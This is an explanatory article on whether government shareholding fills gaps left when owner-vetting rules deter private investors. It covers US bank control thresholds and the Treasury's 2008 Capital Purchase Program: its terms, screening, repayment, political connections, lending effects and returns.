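# Government shareholding when owner vetting deters private investors

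## What does it mean for the state to step in where vetted private investors stay away?

State shareholding means that a government or another public body owns shares in a company. It ranges from nationalisation, where the state takes the whole firm, to minority stakes that leave private owners and managers in place. A state stake can also be a right to acquire shares later, which a government may hold for years without using.

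In banking, and in many countries in defence, energy and telecommunications, a public authority must approve a person or fund before it acquires a significant or controlling holding in a firm. This requirement, called owner vetting, is meant to keep critical firms away from owners who are dishonest, short of money or beholden to a hostile power. It also burdens investors who would be approved, because they must disclose their affairs, wait for an answer and sometimes accept supervision for as long as they hold the shares. If vetting keeps enough of these investors away, the firm runs short of capital, and the government may end up owning it because no other buyer is left.

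US banking is a good, detailed example of owner vetting, because Congress and the Federal Reserve (the Fed), which is the central bank and a main bank supervisor, have been working out for seventy years when an investor controls a bank.

### How US regulators vet a bank's owners

The Change in Bank Control Act of 1978 is one of two federal statutes that govern large purchases of a US bank's shares. It covers any buyer, whether a person or a company. A buyer who wants control must give the responsible agency 60 days' written notice, and the agency can reject the purchase. According to the Federal Reserve's 1979 policy statement, *Change in Bank Control*, the agencies weigh the buyer's finances, competence, experience and integrity, and the effect of the purchase on competition. The buyer must disclose its business history, any criminal conviction, the source of the money and any plan to liquidate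 the bank, sell its assets or merge it. Companies must also submit five years of financial statements.

A control threshold is the size of holding, or degree of influence, at which the law treats an investor as controlling a firm and requires vetting of the investor. For US banks, the fixed threshold is 25 percent of any class of voting shares. Under *Transactions requiring prior notice* (the government's online eCFR text, as of August 2026), the Fed also presumes control at 10 percent if the bank has registered its securities under the Securities Exchange Act, as publicly traded companies do, or if no other holder would have a larger share. The buyer can contest this presumption.

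The Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 applies to companies, including investment funds, and its consequences last much longer than a 60-day notice. A company controls a bank if it holds 25 percent of any class of voting shares, controls the election of most of the directors, or is found by the Fed to exercise a "controlling influence" over management or policies. Congress added the controlling-influence test in 1970 out of concern, according to the Federal Reserve's *Control and Divestiture Proceedings* (2020), that a company could buy a stake just below the fixed thresholds and still direct the bank. The Fed cites a federal appeals court for the view that control requires only "the mere potential for manipulation of a bank".

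Below 5 percent of the votes, the act presumes no control. Between 5 and 25 percent the Fed looks at everything else that ties the investor to the bank, and since 2020 its regulations have spelled out combinations that create a presumption of control. The main ones, from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Rebuttable presumptions of control of a company* (2021), are these:

| Share of any class of votes | The Fed presumes control if, for example, the investor also |
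|---|---|
| 5 percent or more | fills a quarter of the board, supplies the chief executive, or does business with the bank worth 10 percent of the bank's annual revenues or expenses |
| 10 percent or more | holds more than a quarter of a board committee that can bind the bank, deals with the bank on terms other than market terms, or does business worth 5 percent |
| 15 percent or more | supplies the chair of the board or a senior manager, or does business worth 2 percent |
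| Any share, even none | owns one third or more of the bank's total equity |

An investor with less than 10 percent who meets none of the conditions gets the opposite presumption, that it does not control the bank.

A company that controls a bank becomes a bank holding company. The Fed examines it, collects regular reports from it, sets capital and liquidity requirements for it, and restricts its dealings with affiliates. It may own only businesses that are financial in nature or close to it, and must sell any others. It must also act as a "source of strength", which means putting resources into the bank when the bank is in trouble. According to *Private Equity Investments in Financial Institutions*, by the banking lawyer Peter Weinstock (2009), a holding company with assets of $500 million or more in early 2009 needed core capital of at least 4 percent of average assets, and generally 5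 percent. If its bank became undercapitalised, regulators would accept a plan to restore the bank's capital only if the holding company guaranteed the plan.

These duties burden private equity funds most. The funds pool investors' money to buy companies, improve them and sell them again, so a firm considering a bank may also own a hospital chain and a clothing retailer. The law firm Goodwin Procter's *Private Equity Investment In Banking Institutions* (2008) points out that holding-company status extends up the ownership chain to the ultimate parents. It also explains that an investor can become responsible for a bank it has no power to run, because the legal threshold for control is lower than what it takes to control the business in practice.

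The Federal Reserve argues in its September 2008 *Policy Statement on Equity Investments in Banks and Bank Holding Companies* that whoever controls a bank can profit from its success and so should bear the losses if it fails. Otherwise, taxpayers bear the risks that the controlling investor takes. An investor can limit its losses if it also limits its influence over the bank. The Bank Holding Company Act is also meant to keep commercial firms from running banks.

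Many funds took that bargain. Some stopped at 9.9 percent of the votes, which Goodwin Procter calls "a kind of de facto safe harbor". Others went higher and signed passivity commitments, promising not to seek influence over management and usually not to take a board seat. The Fed has since relaxed these terms. Its 2008 statement generally allowed a minority investor one director, and since its 2020 rule it no longer asks for passivity commitments in the ordinary course of business (Arnold & Porter 2020).

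### Shares, warrants and vetoes in one small bank

The instrument determines what an investor gets for its money. A hypothetical bank, Alder, has 10 million ordinary shares worth $10 each, or $100 million of equity. Bad loans have left it needing another $50 million.

Alder could sell 5 million new ordinary shares at $10 each. The buyer would then own 5 million of 15 million shares, giving it a third of the votes and a third of any profits the bank distributes. Ordinary shareholders are paid last if Alder fails, so the buyer could lose its entire investment.

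Preferred stock is safer than ordinary shares, but it usually carries few or no votes and no share in the bank's growth. Suppose that the buyer pays $50 million for preferred stock with a 5 percent dividend. Alder owes the buyer $2.5 million a year before ordinary shareholders receive anything, and would repay the buyer before them in a liquidation. Under the US rules, the Fed would presume that a private fund with this holding controlled Alder, even if the fund had no votes, because the preferred stock would make up $50 million of $150 million in total equity, exactly one third.

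A warrant is a right to buy shares later at a price fixed now. Suppose the holder has a warrant for 1 million Alder shares at $10. The holder does nothing while the share price stays below $10, but if it rises to $16, the holder can pay $10 million for shares worth about $16 million. Governments that buy preferred stock sometimes ask for warrants too, so that the public gains if the company it funded recovers. A warrant carries no votes until the holder uses it to buy shares.

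A golden share, by contrast, gives the state power for little or no money. Alder might issue the government one special share that pays no dividend but lets its holder veto a sale of the bank to foreigners or a move of its head office. How much power the share gives depends entirely on which decisions it covers. Most shareholders would care little about a veto over moving the head office, but a veto over the choice of chief executive comes close to control.

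A single deal can combine these instruments. When the private equity firm Corsair Capital led a group that invested $7 billion in the bank National City, it took ordinary shares at $5, preferred stock that would convert into ordinary shares once shareholders approved, and warrants at $7.10. Weinstock reports that Corsair would have owned 8.8 percent of the bank after exercising all its rights, but that its holding counted as more than 10 percent for regulatory purposes.

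### From vetting to state power

The claim that owner vetting leads to state ownership is a chain of five steps, and Alder can go through all of them.

1. Vetting raises the cost of owning. A fund that buys the 5 million new ordinary shares has a third of the votes, so it becomes a bank holding company and must give up its hospitals and shops.
2. Investors withdraw, or buy less. If the fund stops at 9.9 percent of the votes, it can buy about 1.1 million new shares, for $11 million.
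3. A funding gap opens. This is the difference between the capital a firm needs and what private investors will supply on terms it accepts, in this case $39 million.
4. The state fills the gap by buying equity, because it regards Alder's failure as worse than the expense.
5. The equity brings power over the firm, through votes, vetoes, directors or the mere fact that Alder may need the government's money again.

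People in the industry have themselves said that vetting owners deters investment. Lawyers writing in Mondaq's *Private Equity Investments in Bank Holding Companies* judged that the US regime "has discouraged private equity investment in banks", and many commenters on the 2020 rule told the Federal Reserve that unduly low thresholds inhibit investment. Other commenters feared that looser rules would let companies influence banks without answering to bank regulators.

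The third step needs a further assumption, because the thresholds limit each investor separately. Five funds could buy a million shares each, hold under 7 percent apiece and close the gap completely, provided they did not act in concert. A single fund could also come very close to $50 million by taking mostly nonvoting shares and staying just under one third of total equity. The rules hold back money that comes with influence, so Alder's gap stays open only if the willing investors insist on influence or too few passive ones invest.

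The Fed's reasoning about private shareholders supports the last step. In its 2008 statement, the Fed observed that a bank is likely to heed a large shareholder even if the shares carry no votes, because the bank may want to raise capital again and because a big sale by an unhappy shareholder sends the market a bad signal. Alder would listen at least as closely to a government that holds a third of its equity.

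### A test for substitution

A vetting law and a state stake can exist side by side without one having caused the other. The state has replaced private capital only if private investors would have supplied the money without the vetting, and the state bought in because they stayed away.

Suppose a fund agrees a price with Alder, the regulator rejects the fund, and the government buys the same shares a month later. This is a very clear case of substitution. Suppose instead that Alder's losses are so large that no reasonable investor would buy at any price the bank could accept. The vetting law is still in force and the government still ends up with the shares, but removing the law would have changed nothing. In a third case, approved private buyers are ready and the government buys anyway, perhaps on terms they cannot match. This is crowding out, the displacement of private investment by government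 money or by the expectation of it. The state has then caused the absence of private investors that it might later cite as its reason for buying.

Vetting probably explains part of the state's purchase more often than it explains all or none of it. Suppose the fund would have invested $20 million of the $50 million without vetting but invests only $11 million with it. The state then buys the remaining $39 million, $9 million because of vetting and $30 million because of Alder's bad loans.

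It is much easier to judge whether a private investor would have invested without vetting if regulators refused the investor than if the rules deterred the investor from applying. A refusal leaves a record of the buyer, the price and the date, but an investor who never applies leaves none, so the evidence has to be indirect, such as whether money arrived when regulators relaxed a threshold, or whether similar firms without owner vetting raised capital in the same months. Complaints from investors and their lawyers are weaker evidence, since both would gain from lighter rules whether or not the existing rules kept investors away.

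### Why a government might want shares

The motive behind a purchase also bears on the test, because some state stakes have nothing to do with missing capital.

The most familiar motive is rescue, where the government puts money into a failing firm because its failure would hurt many others. The US Treasury bought preferred stock in banks for this reason in 2008, through the Capital Purchase Program. A rescuer normally wants its stake to be temporary, so preferred stock with a rising dividend suits it better than a permanent block of votes.

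A government may also want to secure strategic supply, meaning the continued domestic production of something it thinks the country cannot do without, such as weapons, energy or advanced chips. This concern recurs in the debate about the US government's 2025 stake in the chipmaker Intel. The motive can apply even when a firm is not near collapse, because private investors may be willing to fund the firm but prefer to build the factory abroad. In that case, capital on the government's terms is scarce. Since funding a firm does not by itself determine where it builds, a government with this motive has reason to want votes or a golden share.

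Governments can acquire shares in exchange for official permission. A company needs a merger approved or an export licensed, and officials ask for equity or a veto in return. Owner vetting can produce a state stake in the same way, since an authority that can refuse a buyer can also ask for shares in return for its approval. Private capital may be plentiful in such a case. Because no investor withdraws and no funding gap opens, the case would be evidence for a link between vetting and state power but against the five-step chain.

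The remaining motive is to share profits with the public. Taxpayers may have funded the research behind a firm's products, or a government may expect a few companies to capture gains that it wants to spread more widely. Nonvoting shares or warrants would be enough for this. If a government says it wants to share profits but also demands the right to appoint directors, it probably has another aim too.

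Officials often give several of these reasons at once, and the terms of the deal can be a better guide to the state's motives than the announcement. Useful details include whether private investors bid, whether the state has a date for selling its shares, and which decisions it can block.

### Capture in two directions

The power that comes with a state stake can be abused. This abuse is called capture, and either the government or the firm can capture the other.

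One danger is that those in power use the firm for their own ends. A minister whose department owns a third of Alder might press it to lend to a political ally, refuse credit to a hostile newspaper, or keep a branch open in a marginal constituency. This would benefit the people in office and harm Alder's other shareholders, its customers and the public whose money bought the shares.

In the other direction, the firm bends public authority to its interests. If bank examiners find more bad loans at Alder, forcing the bank to admit the loss would cut the value of the government's own shares, so the examiners come under pressure to wait. Alder might also win protection from a new competitor, or borrow cheaply because lenders assume that the state will not let its own investment fail. All of this can happen without a minister giving an improper order, because the same government both regulates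 the firm and profits from it.

The percentage of shares is a poor measure of either danger. The Federal Reserve limits business ties between a bank and its minority investors because a major customer, supplier or lender can influence the bank's decisions by threatening to end the relationship, especially if it also has a sizeable block of votes. A government may be a firm's customer, lender, tax collector and regulator at once. A 10 percent state stake in a company that depends on public contracts would look like control by the standard the Fed applies to private investors. Much of that leverage would exist without the shares, though. The shares add a financial interest in the firm's success and, depending on the instrument, a formal role in its decisions.

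## How did the US Treasury buy into banks in 2008, and what came of it?

Between October 2008 and December 2009, the US Treasury bought preferred stock or similar securities from 707 banks. Private investors needed a regulator's approval to take control of a bank. Officials had described a quite different plan when Congress approved the money.

### From troubled assets to shares

The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on September 15, 2008, and the cost of borrowing between banks rose sharply. Five days later the Treasury released a three-page proposal to spend $700 billion on troubled assets, mainly those tied to mortgages. *US Capital Purchase Program* (Lawson and Kulam 2021) traces how the plan changed. Henry Paulson, the Treasury Secretary, assured a House committee that the government would buy assets and later resell them. The House rejected the bill on September 29,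 and the S&P 500 share index fell 8.8 percent. After the vote, Paulson's aides said privately that the government would probably have to put capital into the banks directly, and Paulson told President Bush this was the better course.

On October 3, Congress passed a revised bill creating the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP). The law still referred to troubled assets. But according to GAO's *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2010), a report by Congress's audit agency, it also let the Treasury buy any other financial instrument, including shares, that it judged necessary for financial stability. Paulson first said publicly on October 8 that this allowed him to inject capital. On October 14, the Treasury announced the Capital Purchase Program (CPP), with up to $250 billion for bank shares.

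Officials said they switched from buying assets to buying shares because they had no time to value the assets, and $700 billion would not have been enough anyway. Buying new shares also adds a dollar of capital for every dollar spent. Buying assets adds capital only to the extent that the government overpays, because a bank that sells a security for what it is worth has only swapped one asset for another. Regulators required capital of at least 8 percent of risk-weighted assets, a measure that counts a bank's risky assets in full and its safer ones only in part or not at all. Each new dollar of capital could therefore support up to $12.50 of risk-weighted assets.

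On October 13, Paulson and other senior officials met the chief executives of nine large banks, which together held about 55 percent of US banking assets. Citigroup, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo were to take $25 billion each; Bank of America $15 billion; Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch $10 billion each; Bank of New York Mellon $3 billion; and State Street $2 billion. All nine agreed in less than four hours. The Treasury called the programme voluntary, but Paulson later said that the government would, if necessary, have told the banks they had no choice.

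Officials wanted all nine banks to take the money because, if only weak banks did, taking it would mark a bank as weak and its lenders might withdraw their money. The Treasury therefore described all nine as healthy, although officials privately doubted that some of them were. By mid-January 2009 it had agreed to put another $20 billion each into Citigroup and Bank of America through a separate programme.

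These nine purchases account for $125 billion of the $204.9 billion that the CPP eventually invested, and they do not fit well with the idea that owner vetting leads to state ownership. The Treasury approached the banks without waiting for any of them to seek private money and fail. Massad (2009), in *Legal Analysis of the Investments by the U.S. Department of the Treasury*, notes that Warren Buffett's company Berkshire Hathaway completed an investment in one of the nine, Goldman Sachs, shortly before the CPP began, and that the Treasury seems to have modelled its own contracts on that deal.

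### What the Treasury got for its money

The Treasury offered every publicly traded bank the same terms. The main financial terms are below, with the amounts for a hypothetical bank that has $10 billion of risk-weighted assets and takes the maximum.

| Term | Rule | Example bank |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | 1 to 3 percent of risk-weighted assets, up to $25 billion | $300 million |
| Dividend, first five years | 5 percent a year | $15 million a year |
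| Dividend after five years | 9 percent a year | $27 million a year |
| Warrants | Right to buy ordinary shares worth 15 percent of the investment | $45 million of stock |

The preferred stock had no repayment date, because regulators would not otherwise have counted it as high-quality capital. The increase in the annual dividend from $15 million to $27 million was meant to make the bank replace the Treasury with private investors. The warrants lasted ten years and let the Treasury buy shares at their average price over the 20 trading days before the investment. If that average was $20, the Treasury could buy 2.25 million shares.

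Banks with no publicly traded shares gave the Treasury extra preferred stock, equal to 5 percent of the investment, in place of the warrants on ordinary shares. Mutual banks, which belong to their depositors, and certain closely held companies issued debt at 7.7 percent, rising to 13.8 percent. Because the interest was tax-deductible, their after-tax cost was about the same 5 and 9 percent.

While it held the stock, the Treasury could stop a bank from using the money to reward its shareholders. For the first three years, a publicly traded bank needed the Treasury's permission to raise its ordinary dividend or buy back shares, but it could keep paying its existing dividend.

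The limits on pay were mild at first. They applied to the five highest-paid executives, who could not receive severance worth three years' base pay or more and had to return bonuses based on inaccurate accounts. Officials kept these limits narrow because they feared stricter ones would drive banks away. In February 2009 Congress tightened them for all recipients and restricted bonuses, with more employees covered at banks that received larger investments. At the example bank, the new limits would cover the senior executives and the next ten best-paid employees.

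The Treasury had almost no votes. This was one of the main attractions of preferred stock, since officials did not want the government to become the controlling shareholder of several large banks. The Treasury could vote on mergers that affected its stock, changes to its own rights, and the issue of securities that ranked ahead of its stock. If a bank missed six quarterly dividends, consecutive or not, the Treasury could appoint two directors.

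The holdings were large, though, by the Federal Reserve's standards for private investors. GAO found that core capital at the approved banks averaged about 11 percent of risk-weighted assets. At that ratio, the Treasury would have supplied about a fifth of the example bank's equity. If the bank had started with $600 million in equity, the Treasury's share would have reached one-third, the level at which the Fed presumes control.

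Massad, a corporate lawyer whom Congress's TARP oversight panel had asked to review the contracts, concluded that they made the Treasury a passive investor. The contracts did not require banks to lend the money or even to report how they used it. The British government demanded much more when it bought into its own banks that autumn. It obtained the right to name directors, banned all ordinary dividends, and required the banks to lend and to draw up restructuring plans.

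The contracts allowed the Treasury to amend its agreement with a bank to comply with any change in federal law, whereas an ordinary preferred shareholder is bound by the contract it signed. Massad pointed this out in January 2009, and three weeks later Congress rewrote the pay rules. Because the investor belonged to the same government as the legislature, the banks could not know what terms they had agreed to. This is probably the best evidence from the CPP that state equity brings power over a firm, and that power did not depend on votes.

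### Vetting the recipients

All banks except the first nine had to apply, and the regulators who vetted bank owners now vetted the banks as candidates for public money. Each bank applied first to its main federal regulator, which checked its latest examination rating, on a scale from 1 (sound in every respect) to 5. Banks rated 1, or rated 2 in a recent examination, were presumed suitable, as were some others with good financial ratios, and their applications went straight to an investment committee at the Treasury. A council of the four federal bank regulators considered doubtful cases, typically banks rated 3 with poor ratios. A rating of 4 or 5 normally meant rejection. An assistant secretary of the Treasury made the final decision.

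The regulators judged each bank without counting the effect of the Treasury's money. The CPP was therefore meant for banks that could survive without it. Of the 567 approved institutions whose files GAO reviewed, 93 percent had a rating of 1 or 2, but about a quarter of the ratings were more than a year old when the bank applied.

Regulators received 2,895 applications and sent 1,480 of them on to the council or the Treasury. Of the 1,403 that reached the Treasury, 738 led to investments (some institutions applied more than once), 658 were withdrawn and 7 were turned down. Formal refusals were rare because regulators told weak applicants to withdraw. At the three agencies that kept count, about half of the early withdrawals followed such advice. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which handled 1,814 of the applications, did not record why its applicants withdrew.

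This makes it hard to say whether the screening was fair. Several officials checked each approval, but a regional office could advise a bank to withdraw without higher-level review, and the Treasury did not ask for the reasons. The FDIC's inspector general found that one regional office had suggested withdrawal to three banks that were well capitalised and met the Treasury's guidelines, because it thought they were badly managed. The office may have been right about the managers, but a bank that withdrew on its advice had no formal refusal to contest.

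Private ownership also affected a bank's chances of getting Treasury money. Banks under foreign control were not eligible, but regulators could weigh a signed merger agreement or a confirmed private investment against a poor rating. The programme thus favoured banks that had already found private money, which would not be expected if the state were simply filling gaps left by private investors. A slow decision on a new owner could presumably both delay the private investment and weaken the bank's case for Treasury money, since an investor still waiting for approval was not yet confirmed.

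The screening may even have determined who would own a bank. Massad describes a case in which the Treasury promised PNC money on condition that it acquire National City, the bank in which Corsair Capital's group had agreed to invest $7 billion. Some people alleged that officials had told National City to merge and that it would get no money from the CPP. If this is true, a bank that had attracted private equity despite the rules on owners lost its independence because the state declined to invest in it.

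### Where the money went and how it came back

The CPP reached banks in 48 states, but most of the money went to a few. According to the Congressional Oversight Panel's *Small Banks in the Capital Purchase Program* (2010), 17 banks with more than $100 billion in assets received 81 percent of it, and the other 690 recipients shared the remaining 19 percent, about $40 billion. The average investment was $290 million, yet half of the institutions received less than $11 million. (These figures cover the CPP alone. TARP also paid for rescues on other terms, among them General Motors.)

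The large banks repaid the Treasury quickly, mainly because Congress changed the rules. Under the original contracts, a bank that wanted to repay within three years first had to raise new private equity worth at least a quarter of the Treasury's investment. The American Recovery and Reinvestment Act of February 2009 removed this condition and required the Treasury to accept repayment if the bank's regulator agreed, even if no private capital replaced it. The act also tightened the pay rules for participating banks, which gave their executives a strong reason to repay.

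In May 2009 the Federal Reserve published stress tests, which estimated how the largest banks would fare if the economy worsened. Nine of the 17 tested banks in the CPP repaid the Treasury in June, after selling new ordinary shares. Regulators thought the other eight were weaker. In November the Fed told them they could leave the CPP early if they raised at least $1 of ordinary equity for every $2 they repaid.

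The regulators relaxed this requirement within weeks. Bank of America, Wells Fargo and PNC all resisted selling as many shares as the regulators wanted, according to *Exiting TARP* (2011), by the special inspector general for TARP (SIGTARP). Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Citigroup made repayments in December 2009, but only Citigroup met the one-for-two minimum, and it did so partly with other kinds of capital. Citigroup completed its exit from the CPP a year later. SIGTARP concludes that the regulators gave way partly because the government wanted to reduce its stakes, and partly because of pressure from banks that wanted to escape the pay limits and the stigma.

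In this episode, the banks used their influence over their regulators to push for the state's exit as a shareholder. SIGTARP thought the banks might have ended up stronger if the regulators had waited. Even so, the three banks sold $49.1 billion of new ordinary shares between them that December, and the FDIC's insistence on more ordinary equity left the large banks better capitalised than before TARP.

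Small banks found it much harder to leave the program. By July 2010, fewer than a tenth had repaid, and many had no access to the stock market. The number of institutions that missed a payment to the Treasury rose from 8 in February 2009 to 123 in August 2010. The screening had some predictive value. GAO identified 66 approved institutions that had looked marginal at the outset. Of these, 39 percent had missed at least one payment, compared with 20 percent of all recipients.

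The Treasury could name directors to a bank's board once the bank had missed six dividends. According to *The carrot and the stick*, a study of these appointments, many banks missed five dividends but far fewer missed a sixth. Banks evidently found the money for a dividend to avoid having government directors. Where the Treasury did name directors, the banks performed better, paid their chief executives less and rose in value on the stock market. These results suggest that a narrow power, tied to a clear failure by the firm, can protect public money without politicians running the bank.

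From March 2012 the Treasury auctioned its preferred stock in many of the remaining banks. The auctions covered 190 institutions and raised about $3 billion, often at a discount. Private funds bought the stock of about 70 percent of the auctioned banks, and only 45 banks managed to buy back some of their own. Some funds later sold the shares back to the banks at a profit. SIGTARP objected that the new holders had no ties to the communities the banks served. Others defended the sales as a way to bring in private capital, and officials worked with bank regulators to keep buyers within the ownership limits. The Treasury's shareholding therefore gave private funds a way to invest in small banks, at prices that reflected several years of trouble.

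Another 137 recipients moved into a cheaper programme for small-business lenders, 28 moved into one for banks in poor areas, and 34 went into bankruptcy or receivership. By late 2019 only two banks still owed the Treasury money under the CPP, and together they owed $17.4 million.

### Did connections help?

Political favouritism is a risk when officials choose which firms receive public capital. Duchin and Sosyura (2012), in *The politics of government investment*, tested for it using hand-collected data on which firms had applied for TARP money. Simply comparing recipients with all other banks would have mixed the government's choices with the banks' own decisions to apply. They examined several kinds of connection, including a bank's location in a politician's district, lobbying, campaign contributions and directors with political ties. Connected firms were more likely to receive money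 than unconnected firms with similar characteristics.

An earlier draft, *TARP Investments* (2010), traced the effect to ties with members of congressional finance committees and to bank representatives on the boards of the regional Federal Reserve Banks. Li (2013) found much the same pattern. The Fed ties are perhaps more troubling, since the Fed helped decide which applications went forward.

Officials who ran the programme say they sent all calls from Congress to the assistant secretary and kept them away from the staff who reviewed applications. That safeguard would not have covered the regulators' regional offices, where many applications ended. Duchin and Sosyura found that the Treasury's investments in connected firms did worse than those in unconnected ones, which counts against the innocent explanation that officials knew more about connected banks and could tell which were sound.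 Their evidence concerns who received the money and does not show that the Treasury later used its stakes to direct banks for political ends.

### Lending, risk and competition

Paulson told the commission investigating the crisis that more lending was the "whole purpose" of the programme. Researchers disagree about whether lending increased. In *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios* (2014), Duchin and Sosyura compared the mortgages, large corporate loans and securities investments of banks that the government approved with those of applicants that it denied. Lawson and Kulam report that the study found no significant effect on the volume of credit. However, approved banks' loans became 5.4 percent riskier relative to those of banks that received no aid.

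This change did not show up in the banks' capital ratios, because the rules gave a risky mortgage the same weight as a safe one. A bank could replace a low-interest loan to a reliable borrower with a high-interest loan to a less reliable one and report the same risk-weighted assets. The Treasury's money also raised the bank's capital ratio, so supervisors who relied on that ratio would have thought the bank had become safer.

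Li, by contrast, estimated that the investments increased the supply of bank loans by 6.36 percent. Puddu and Waelchli found that recipients made 19 percent more small-business loans, though the effect was significant only in counties with high unemployment. Black and Hazelwood followed 81 banks and found no increase in the volume of business lending. In their sample, the larger recipients made riskier business loans and the smallest made safer ones.

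Researchers may disagree partly because they chose different banks, loans and comparison groups. They also have to separate the effect of the Treasury's money from other influences on lending in 2009, such as weak demand from borrowers. The Congressional Oversight Panel saw very little evidence that small banks had lent more because of the CPP. The contracts did not require banks to lend, so the mixed results are not surprising.

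Lawson and Kulam describe two studies of competition among banks. Berger and Roman measured each recipient's share of assets in its local markets and its Lerner index, which shows how far a firm's prices exceed the cost of producing one more unit. Both rose significantly for recipients, most of all for those that repaid early. Koetter and Noth asked whether expectations of a bailout distorted the interest rates charged by sound banks that received no money. They found an effect of only about 0.045 percentage points, which faded after 2010.

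The two results are compatible, because recipients could gain market share without the other banks changing their prices much. Berger and Roman's findings deserve some caution because the banks that repaid early were also the strongest, and strong banks often gain on their competitors in a crisis, whether or not the government owns shares in them.

Calomiris and Khan argued in 2015 that the warrants discouraged banks from selling new shares to private buyers, because the Treasury would take part of any gain. This effect was strongest at banks whose value had fallen furthest, which were also the banks that most needed private investors. If the example bank has 50 million ordinary shares worth $20 each, the Treasury, with its right to buy 2.25 million more, would take about 4 percent of any rise above $20. If the bank has only 15 million shares at that price, because the market now values it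 at $300 million, the Treasury would take 13 percent.

Calomiris and Khan would have rewarded banks for raising private capital and banned all ordinary dividends while the Treasury held its stock. The Treasury had feared that the largest banks might refuse to take part under such a ban. Calomiris and Khan also found that the limits on executive pay made banks less willing to accept the money. Conditions that protect the public can therefore deter firms from accepting public capital, just as owner vetting can deter investors from offering private capital.

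### Why a profit does not settle whether the price was fair

By November 2019 the Treasury had received about $226.8 billion from the CPP, counting some stock that it had exchanged into another programme. Repayments made up $196.6 billion of this, dividends and interest $19.1 billion, warrants $8.1 billion and auctions $3.0 billion. The total was about $21.9 billion, or 10.7 percent, more than the $204.9 billion invested. GAO's *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2016) reports a similar surplus, but also gives the Treasury's lower estimate that the programme would earn about $16 billion over its lifetime.

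The public got its money back, but whether it was paid enough for the risk also depends on what could have happened. Suppose the Treasury invests $100 in a bank for a year at 5 percent, and the bank has a 10 percent chance of failing and repaying nothing. The average return is 0.9 × $105, or $94.50, so the Treasury gives away $5.50 on the day it invests. Nine times out of ten, its accounts will still show a profit of $5. To break even on average, it would have to charge about 11 percent, and a private investor would want more than that because the loss would come in the middle of a crisis.

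Spreading the money over 707 banks did not remove this problem, because banks tend to fail together. The good result is therefore closer to one lucky outcome than to 707 independent ones.

The terms private investors got at the time are a better test. Massad found that Berkshire Hathaway's price terms for Goldman Sachs were much more favourable to the investor than the Treasury's. Goldman was one of the stronger banks, and the Treasury charged weaker banks the same 5 percent, so their discount was probably larger.

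Veronesi and Zingales (2009) used market prices to estimate the costs and benefits of the first $125 billion. They estimated that the plan raised the combined value of the large banks' shares and debt by about $132 billion and cost taxpayers $25 billion to $47 billion, depending on whether the cost includes the FDIC's guarantee of bank debt and the economic losses that taxes cause. This implies a net gain of $85 billion to $107 billion, but the benefits went to the banks' shareholders and creditors while taxpayers bore the cost. The government could provide such a subsidy at the outset and still make a cash profit ten years later.

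Other public support helped produce that profit. The Federal Reserve lent to the banks, the FDIC guaranteed their debts, and in November 2008 the government agreed to cover most losses above a certain amount on about $301 billion of Citigroup's assets. This support made bank shares and dividends safer, but the CPP's accounts do not include the risk that taxpayers took on through these guarantees.

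A government may still have good reason to accept less than a private investor would, and even a rescue that lost money could have been worthwhile, because the public benefits if the financial system survives. The cost of borrowing between banks fell sharply after the Treasury announced its share purchases in October 2008, although other emergency measures began at about the same time.

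## Did owner vetting cause the shortage of private bank capital in 2008?

The US Treasury bought bank shares in 2008 on terms that private investors would probably have refused. Whether it needed to buy them depends on why private investors were supplying so little capital. Owner vetting kept some of them away, but the banks' debts, doubts about the value of their assets and the prospect of cheap government money would have held back investment even without vetting.

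### The case against the ownership rules

In the middle of the crisis, Coates and Scharfstein (2009) argued for looser rules in *Lowering the Cost of Bank Recapitalization*. Private equity funds had large sums that their investors had committed but the funds had not yet spent, and many of these commitments would expire within several years. The funds had few other good uses for the money, because they could not easily borrow to buy companies or sell the ones they owned on the stock market. A revival of bank lending would also have helped their existing companies. But most of those companies were outside finance, so the funds could not become bank holding companies. Coates and Scharfstein concluded that the rules shut out investors who had good reason to rescue the banks.

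Coates and Scharfstein proposed that the Federal Reserve let an investor hold up to 10 percent of a bank's votes for five or ten years without negotiating over control. They said the Fed presumed control at 5 percent, which overstates the rule. The law presumed only that an investor below 5 percent did not have control. Still, an investor who went much higher usually had to agree with the Fed on limits to its influence. Coates and Scharfstein thought the control rules did the most damage at troubled banks. An investor in a weak bank is likely to want a board seat or a contractual right to block risky decisions, and the Fed could treat either as a sign of control.

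Lawyers writing in Mondaq also complained that much of the available capital remained "on the sidelines". They wanted Congress to raise the threshold for presuming control to one-third of the votes and the fixed threshold to 50 percent. In Bank Director's *A Missed Opportunity for Private Equity*, the bank investor Eggemeyer said he thought the Fed was "deathly afraid" of private equity. All of them stood to gain from looser rules.

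Better evidence comes from the FDIC, which insures deposits and sells failed banks. *Private-Equity-Backed Acquisitions of Failed Banks, 2008–2013* (French, Hamm and colleagues, 2021), which draws on what FDIC staff saw during the crisis, reports that the vast majority of private equity money in banks went into stakes of 24.9 percent or less. Some investors arranged their purchases to avoid filing even the notice that the Change in Bank Control Act requires. The rules clearly affected how funds invested, but they did not necessarily reduce the total amount that banks raised, because other investors could buy the shares that a fund did not buy.

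Coates and Scharfstein's main example of what looser rules could achieve was IndyMac, a mortgage lender with about $31 billion in assets that failed in July 2008. IndyMac was a thrift, a type of savings institution with its own regulator and a 10 percent threshold for presumed control. A group of private equity investors bought its business from the FDIC in March 2009. The two largest investors, Paulson & Co. and J.C. Flowers, each took 24.99 percent of the new holding company and accepted limits on their influence.

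The IndyMac sale shows that funds would buy a thrift on favorable terms, but it does not show that a 10 percent threshold would have brought them into Citigroup. IndyMac had already failed, so its old shareholders could not refuse the sale, and the FDIC had agreed to share future losses with the buyers. Investors in a bank that was still open got neither advantage.

### Why shareholders might refuse new capital

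Coates and Scharfstein attributed the lack of new bank equity to debt overhang, in which part of any new equity benefits existing creditors. They mentioned loosening ownership rules only in the last of their six conclusions, as something to consider if other remedies were not enough.

A simple example shows how debt overhang works. A bank owes its creditors 100. Its assets will be worth either 120 or 80, with equal probability. The bank considers selling new shares for 10 and keeping the cash.

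| | Good outcome | Bad outcome | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without new equity** | | | |
| Assets | 120 | 80 | 100 |
| Creditors receive | 100 | 80 | 90 |
| Shareholders receive | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| **With 10 of new equity** | | | |
| Assets | 130 | 90 | 110 |
| Creditors receive | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| All shareholders receive | 30 | 0 | 15 |

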